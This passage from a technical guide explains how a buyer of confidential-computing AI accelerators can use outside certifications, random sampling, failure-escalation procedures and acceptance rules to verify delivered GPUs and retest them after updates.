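Publishing the design also does not prove that the delivered chip matches it. The maker connects Caliptra to the rest of the chip, programs the fuses and installs the device's secrets at the factory, and a mistake in any of these steps could undermine a sound design. Keysight offers audits for the Caliptra trademark that verify how a maker has implemented the root of trust. The buyer should ask for the audit result, the Caliptra version in the chip and a list of the maker's changes. The buyer should do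 so even if the maker helped found the project, since such a company can still sell accelerators without Caliptra.

### Which tests outside evidence can replace

Outside evidence can replace a test when the result is the same for every unit of a model and version, and the reviewer examined that version. It can reduce a test if it covers the design but not how the delivered unit behaves. It can only supplement a test whose result depends on the unit, its settings or the buyer's own software. If the delivered firmware version differs from the one reviewed, outside evidence can only supplement a test in all of these cases.

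Outside evidence is no stronger for a cloud customer who cannot run the owner's tests than it is for the owner. The customer should therefore record the criteria those tests would check as accepted on someone else's word.

| Criterion | Best outside evidence | Effect on the buyer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware has no known source-code flaws | S.A.F.E. Scope 1 report, plus later bulletins | Replace; the buyer has no equivalent test |
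| Encryption algorithms work correctly | FIPS 140-3 certificate | Replace |
| Chip resists fault injection and side channels | S.A.F.E. Scope 3 report with attacks on the same chip | Replace; a design review alone leaves the question partly open |
| Maker handles keys safely at the factory | Common Criteria evaluation with site visits | Replace, for the sites and period covered |
| Chip refuses altered or unsigned firmware | S.A.F.E. Scope 1 report | Reduce; skip the direct write to flash, but keep the trials through the driver and update tools |
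| Chip refuses rollback | S.A.F.E. Scope 1 report | Reduce; try only the release just below the agreed minimum |
| Host cannot read or change protected memory | S.A.F.E. Scope 2 report that covers the exposed registers | Reduce; compare the register scan with the reviewed list, but keep the known-pattern test |
| Data on the link is encrypted | FIPS 140-3 certificate and S.A.F.E. Scope 2 report | Reduce; keep the staging-buffer test |
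| Device follows SPDM | Conformance log from an outside laboratory | Reduce; one successful attestation is enough |
| Reset erases leftover data | S.A.F.E. Scope 2 report, if it covers resets | Reduce; test the resets that the buyer will use |
| Delivered unit is genuine and has the agreed versions and mode | Certificate for the product model | Supplement |
| Buyer's verifier refuses false, stale and borrowed reports | Review of the verifier software | Supplement; the result depends on the buyer's policy |
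| Key server fails closed | Review of the key server | Supplement |
| Tenants on a shared server cannot reach each other's data | Provider's audit and S.A.F.E. Scope 2 report | Supplement; the result depends on the operator's settings |

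## How many devices to test, when to accept and when to test again

Outside evidence can shorten the list of tests, but the buyer still has to decide how many devices to put through the remaining ones. The number depends mainly on whether a test's result can differ between two accelerators of the same model.

### Design tests and device tests

A design test checks behaviour that the circuits and firmware determine for every unit, such as whether the chip refuses altered firmware, so testing a few devices can be enough for one firmware version. A device test checks what can differ between two cards in the same shipment: identity, firmware version, mode and measurements. Tests of the verifier and key server are also design tests, because testing one installation can be enough for one version of the software and policy.

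Design test results apply to the rest of the delivery only if attestation shows the same firmware and settings on every device. Skipping the device tests would therefore weaken the design results too.

The times in the table are rough estimates for one tester with working scripts. Times for device tests are per server.

| Test | Group | Rough time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, labels, slots and serial numbers | Device | 15 minutes | Low |
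| Platform certificate | Device | 5 minutes | Mismatch after an unrecorded repair |
| Firmware, driver and microcode versions | Device | 2 minutes | Low |
| Confidential mode, ready flag and link status | Device | 2 minutes | A mode change resets the chip |
| Attestation of processor, accelerators and switches with fresh nonces | Device | 5 minutes | False failure |
| Release of a test key | Device | 5 minutes | Low |
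| Known-pattern search with control run | Design | Half a day | Tester leaves protection off |
| Register scans | Design | 2 hours | Low |
| Host writes; mode switch during a workload | Design | Half a day | Card hangs |
| Access from other GPUs, devices, tenants and partitions | Design | 1 day | Disturbs other users |
| Debugging tools and management controller | Design | 2 hours | Low |
| Staging-buffer search; altered and replayed ciphertext | Design | 1 day | Driver crashes |
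| Link encryption, TDISP and SPDM conformance | Design | Half a day | Session ends |
| Leftover data after each way of ending a session | Design | 1 day | Low |
| False, stale and altered reports | Design | 1 day | Low |
| Changed launch settings, disabled keys and outages | Design | 2 days | Interrupts a shared key server |
| Reports from two servers; modified driver; proof of location | Design | Half a day | Low |
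| Firmware trials, recovery and rollback | Design | 3 days | Card no longer starts; update is irreversible |
| Altered image written directly to flash | Design | Laboratory work | Loss of the card or its warranty |

Excluding laboratory work, the design tests take two to three working weeks in total. A delivery of 2,000 accelerators fills 250 servers with eight each, so running every design test on every server would take one tester more than ten years.

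Three devices from different servers are a reasonable number for design tests other than the firmware trials. If one fails, the other two help show whether the unit or the design is at fault. The buyer needs separate results for each combination of accelerator model, firmware, driver and server model.

US federal purchasing has a similar procedure called first article testing, in which officials approve an early unit before full production. *Subpart 9.3* (2026) normally exempts products sold on the commercial market, which would include most accelerators. A private buyer can still ask to test the first few servers before the supplier ships the rest.

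Device tests are short enough to run on every device delivered. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs, states that every new or repaired server must pass a hardware stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours. The automated device tests would lengthen such a test by less than a fifth. The NSA likewise recommends testing random samples only until the buyer has fully automated the tests.

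### What a sample can show

Sampling is useful for checks that are too slow to run on every device but whose results could differ between devices. For example, a manufacturing defect might disable the memory filter on a single card, and only a known-pattern search or a register scan on that card would reveal it.

If a share *p* of all devices is bad, the chance that *n* random devices all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample, at 95 per cent confidence:

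*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 devices, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010), a report on testing nuclear weapons, gives the general formula. The "rule of three", a shortcut that divides 3 by the sample size, also gives 1 per cent here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes the rule as very accurate for large samples.

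A clean sample of 300 therefore leaves room for up to about 20 bad devices among 2,000. Suppose the buyer wants to find at least one bad device if there are 10. The tester never picks the same device twice, so the chance of missing all 10 with *n* tests is:

(2000 − *n*)/2000 × (1999 − *n*)/1999 × … × (1991 − *n*)/1991

The chance of finding none is 5.02 per cent with 516 tests and 4.99 per cent with 517, so the buyer needs 517 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

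| Bad devices among 2,000 | Chance that 300 tests find one | Chance that 517 tests find one | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 99.8% | 277 |
| 10 | 80% | 95% | 517 |
| 1 | 15% | 26% | 1,900 |

These figures are correct only if the test detects every bad device. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 bad devices with 517 tests falls from 95 to about 90 per cent.

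Sampling saves little work on a small delivery. To be 90 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the devices are good, Darby calculates that a buyer must test 45 devices from a very large population, 37 out of 100 or 18 out of 20, and all of them must pass. Darby found that an older formula gave 32 instead of 37 for the population of 100, so a buyer should use the exact calculation for small numbers.

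### Why the sample must be random

The arithmetic works only if every device has the same chance of selection. A supplier who chooses the sample can leave out the bad devices, and a tester who tests only the nearest rack may miss a fault in another production batch.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors, not data-centre operators, name a random sample of chips by their identifiers. A buyer can do the same by picking serial numbers at random from the packing list after delivery and telling the supplier which devices were chosen only when testing begins.

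Serial numbers on labels are weak evidence of a device's identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to Supermicro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. The tester should therefore match each selected serial number to a device that answers an attestation request.

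Choosing whole servers is convenient, but it makes bad GPUs easier to miss if they are concentrated in a few servers. Testing all eight GPUs in 65 random servers covers 520 GPUs, slightly more than the 517 above. If the 10 bad GPUs are all in two servers, however, the chance of picking at least one of those servers is only 1 − (185/250 × 184/249) = 45 per cent. The buyer would need to test 194 servers for a 95 per cent chance. Drawing 517 individual GPUs at random avoids this problem, but they would be spread over about 227 of the 250 servers.

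### One deliberately altered device

Sampling works well for finding problems that affect many devices. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, can rely on sampling because inspectors need to catch only one of the many chips in each run. But an attacker who wants to steal weights may need to alter only one server, and a sample of 517 would miss a single altered device about three times out of four.

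The buyer therefore has to run the device tests on every unit. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, from a statistics textbook, states that only full inspection can ensure that every item in any delivery meets the standard.

Testing every device will still miss alterations that the tests cannot detect. For example, a device that passively records traffic between a card and its connector would probably not change the attestation report, so the buyer would have to look inside the server to find it. If opening every server is impractical, the buyer can inspect a random sample and any suspicious deliveries. *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, a US government security control reproduced by myctrl.tools, lists changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller as reasons to inspect.

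### False alarms across a delivery

Sound devices sometimes fail a test because of a network fault, a known bug or a mistake in the test program. If this happens to 0.5 per cent of them, a delivery of 2,000 will produce about 10 false failures. The actual number will usually be between 4 and 17, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

The false-failure rate applies to each test. If six independent device tests each have a rate of 0.5 per cent, about 3 per cent of sound devices, or about 59 in this delivery, will fail at least one.

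Suppose that one device has been altered and the test detects it. The tester sees about 11 failures, only one of which comes from an altered device. A department that has already explained ten false alarms may be tempted to dismiss the remaining failure, so each failure needs its own investigation.

Operators of large clusters face a similar problem with hardware checks. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes checks tuned to fail on fewer than 1 per cent of successful jobs. This figure is only a rough guide because it counts jobs, not devices. The buyer can measure how often its own tests wrongly fail a good device on the first servers to arrive.

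In a sample of 517 sound devices, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent produces at least one failure more than 90 per cent of the time. "No failures" in the sampling rule should therefore mean no confirmed failures, but a device with an unexplained failure should not count as sound.

### Repeating, isolating and escalating a failure

An agreed procedure keeps either side from repeating a test until it gives the result they want.

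1. **Save the evidence.** Keep the raw output, the attestation report and its nonce before resetting anything. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide to returning faulty GPUs, recommends running the company's log-collection script immediately after a problem.
2. **Keep the device out of service.** Put no real data on it, and make sure the key server refuses to give it real keys.
3. **Check the test.** Run it on a device that has already passed, with the same program and versions. If that device fails too, look for a fault in the network, the verifier or the script.
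4. **Repeat the test.** Use a new nonce, then repeat after a full power-off, because some known attestation faults survive a reboot.
5. **Isolate the fault.** Reseat the card, try a known good card in its slot, then try the suspect card in another server. NVIDIA uses these steps to find out whether a fault follows the card or the system.
6. **Escalate.** Send the supplier the evidence by the contract's deadline, with steps to reproduce the failure.

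Passing one retest after a failure is weak evidence that a device is sound. A faulty device that fails half the time has an even chance of passing one retest and a 1 in 8 chance of passing three in a row. A sound device with a false-failure rate of 0.5 per cent passes all three 98.5 per cent of the time. The buyer can therefore require three passes, as well as an explanation of the original failure. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a fleet whose operators use a "two-strike" rule for each health check to identify servers that fail repeatedly. A buyer could similarly ask for a replacement after a second failure on a different day.

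Heat can also distort results. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026) report in *Guard* that a GPU's clock fell from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz when its temperature rose from 50 to 77°C. A tester who uses transfer speed or timing as evidence should record the temperature and, if a result is suspicious, repeat the test on a cool device.

Swapping cards may break seals, so the supplier's written permission to test should cover that too. If eight GPUs share one board, comparing the suspect GPU with its neighbours may be the only practical option.

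NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* says the company usually requires its field diagnostic before a return. According to the returns guide, this program checks calculations, data transfers and memory, but the guide mentions no isolation test, so a card that leaks protected memory to the host could pass. If the card passes, NVIDIA asks for evidence that the failure moves with the card, so the swap in step 5 is especially useful. NVIDIA also refuses returns for faults that occur only with memory error correction off, so the tester should leave it on.

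If far more devices fail than expected, the tester should suspect a common cause. With 10 false failures expected, 18 or more would occur by chance in only about 1 delivery in 70. The buyer should then pause acceptance of the whole delivery and compare the failed devices' versions, batches and racks. The buyer should also pause acceptance after a confirmed failure in a design test, even if only one device fails.

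### Accepting, accepting with conditions and rejecting

A skipped or inconclusive test does not count as a pass. *Server acceptance with accelerators requires full load*, an article by the server supplier gse.kz, treats missing results as insufficient evidence and advises keeping the first failure on record even if a repeat test passes. If a required test cannot run, the buyer can find another method, require the supplier to provide the missing material, or formally change the criterion. Relying on the maker's statement instead of a test changes the criterion, and the person who accepts the delivery should sign that change.

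| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every device passes its device tests, and the delivered version passes every required design test | Accept |
| A required test is skipped or inconclusive | Postpone the decision |
| The supplier can correct a limited defect that exposes no content, such as a missing log entry | Accept conditionally, if the contract allows it |
| One device has a revoked certificate or a confirmed measurement mismatch | Reject that device |
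| The host reads protected memory because of a design flaw, or the chip runs altered firmware | Reject all devices with that design and version |
| The buyer's own verifier or key server accepts a bad report | Correct it and repeat the test; this is no reason to reject the hardware |

Conditional acceptance needs a written description of the defect, a person responsible for correcting it, a deadline and a test to confirm the correction. Until the affected devices pass that test, the buyer should keep confidential data off them. *FAR Overhaul*, the revised US federal purchasing rules, advises officials to withhold at least the cost of the correction from payment. Private buyers can write the same term into their contracts.

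The federal rules normally require the government to reject goods with serious defects that the supplier cannot correct in time. They allow exceptions for reasons such as urgency, but the technical department must agree and the government must receive a price reduction or something else of value. A buyer that plans to run confidential models should not use such an exception to accept accelerators that failed an isolation test, because a discount does not protect the model weights. The buyer could still keep the hardware for public data.

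Suppliers should normally get a chance to correct or replace failed goods. Under the federal rules, they usually do so at no extra cost to the government, and the standard clause for fixed-price supplies lets the government charge suppliers for retests after a rejection. A private contract should include both terms and require the supplier to test replacements as if they were new deliveries.

The buyer also has to act quickly. *FAR Overhaul* warns that late notice of a rejection can legally amount to acceptance. Design tests can take up to three weeks, plus time for repeats, so a two-week inspection period would be too short. If the tester suspects that a device is counterfeit, the buyer should take legal advice before returning it, because it may be evidence. The federal rules allow agencies to have such items held for an investigation.

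### When to test again

In its catalogue of security controls, NIST calls for organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment and then verify the affected controls after installation. An owner can keep one server as the test environment, run the design tests there after each update, and run the device tests on the other servers as they receive the update.

| Event | Design tests on a few devices | Tests on each affected device |
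|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware update | Isolation, data in transit, leftover data, firmware trials and rollback | All except physical inspection |
| Driver update | Staging buffer, leftover data, driver loading and modified-driver test | Versions, mode, attestation and test key |
| Update to the processor's firmware or the hypervisor | Isolation, data in transit and processor-side attestation | Versions, mode, attestation and test key |
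| Repair or replacement | None if the part has the same model and version; otherwise as for a new design | All, with updated certificates and server pairs |
| Relocation | Proof of location and access to the verifier, if used | All |
| Newly published flaw | A test for the flaw, where one exists; after the fix, the tests for that update | Versions, compared with the maker's list |
| Changed reference values or revocation data | Old, missing and unapproved values | Attestation and test key |
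| New verifier, policy or key server | All tests of bad reports, outages and key release | Test key |
| Change in how tenants share GPUs or switches | Access between tenants and leftover data | Mode and attestation |

When reference values change, the buyer should ask the maker why. A file for a new release gives little information about the installed version, but the maker may have withdrawn an old value because of a flaw. In that case, the buyer should follow the row for newly published flaws.

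A new order of the same model may also need new design tests. *Subpart 9.3* lists three reasons to repeat first article testing: changes in processes or specifications, a long break in production, and a problem that an earlier product developed during its life. The buyer can require the supplier to report such changes before the next shipment.

Some tests should run automatically even without a known change. According to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*, US government cloud services must check security functions at start-up or restart and at least monthly, and alert staff to failures. NVIDIA lists host reboots, virtual-machine restarts and GPU resets among the events that operators need a procedure for. Requiring a new attestation before each key release repeats part of the device tests at every start. This matters most to cloud customers, who may receive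 a different machine each time.

### What to keep

The acceptance file should let another engineer check the decision without asking the original tester. Besides the version record and the raw evidence for each criterion, it should contain:

- the list of devices from which the tester drew the sample, the method of selection and the selected serial numbers
- every attempt at a test, including failures that a later repeat did not reproduce
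- the number of devices tested, skipped, failed and inconclusive for each criterion
- the explanation for each failure, with any repair or change made before the repeat
- exceptions and conditions, with the name of the person who approved each one
- the final decision, its date and the devices it covers
- every later change and the tests that followed it

The tester should confirm that the files open on another computer. Test markers and nonces can stay in the archive, but real encryption keys and passwords should not. NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep records of changes. For accelerators, a sensible minimum is the device's time in service plus any period in which the buyer can still make a claim. If a maker then announces a flaw in one firmware version, the owner can search the saved attestation reports to find which devices ran it and when.
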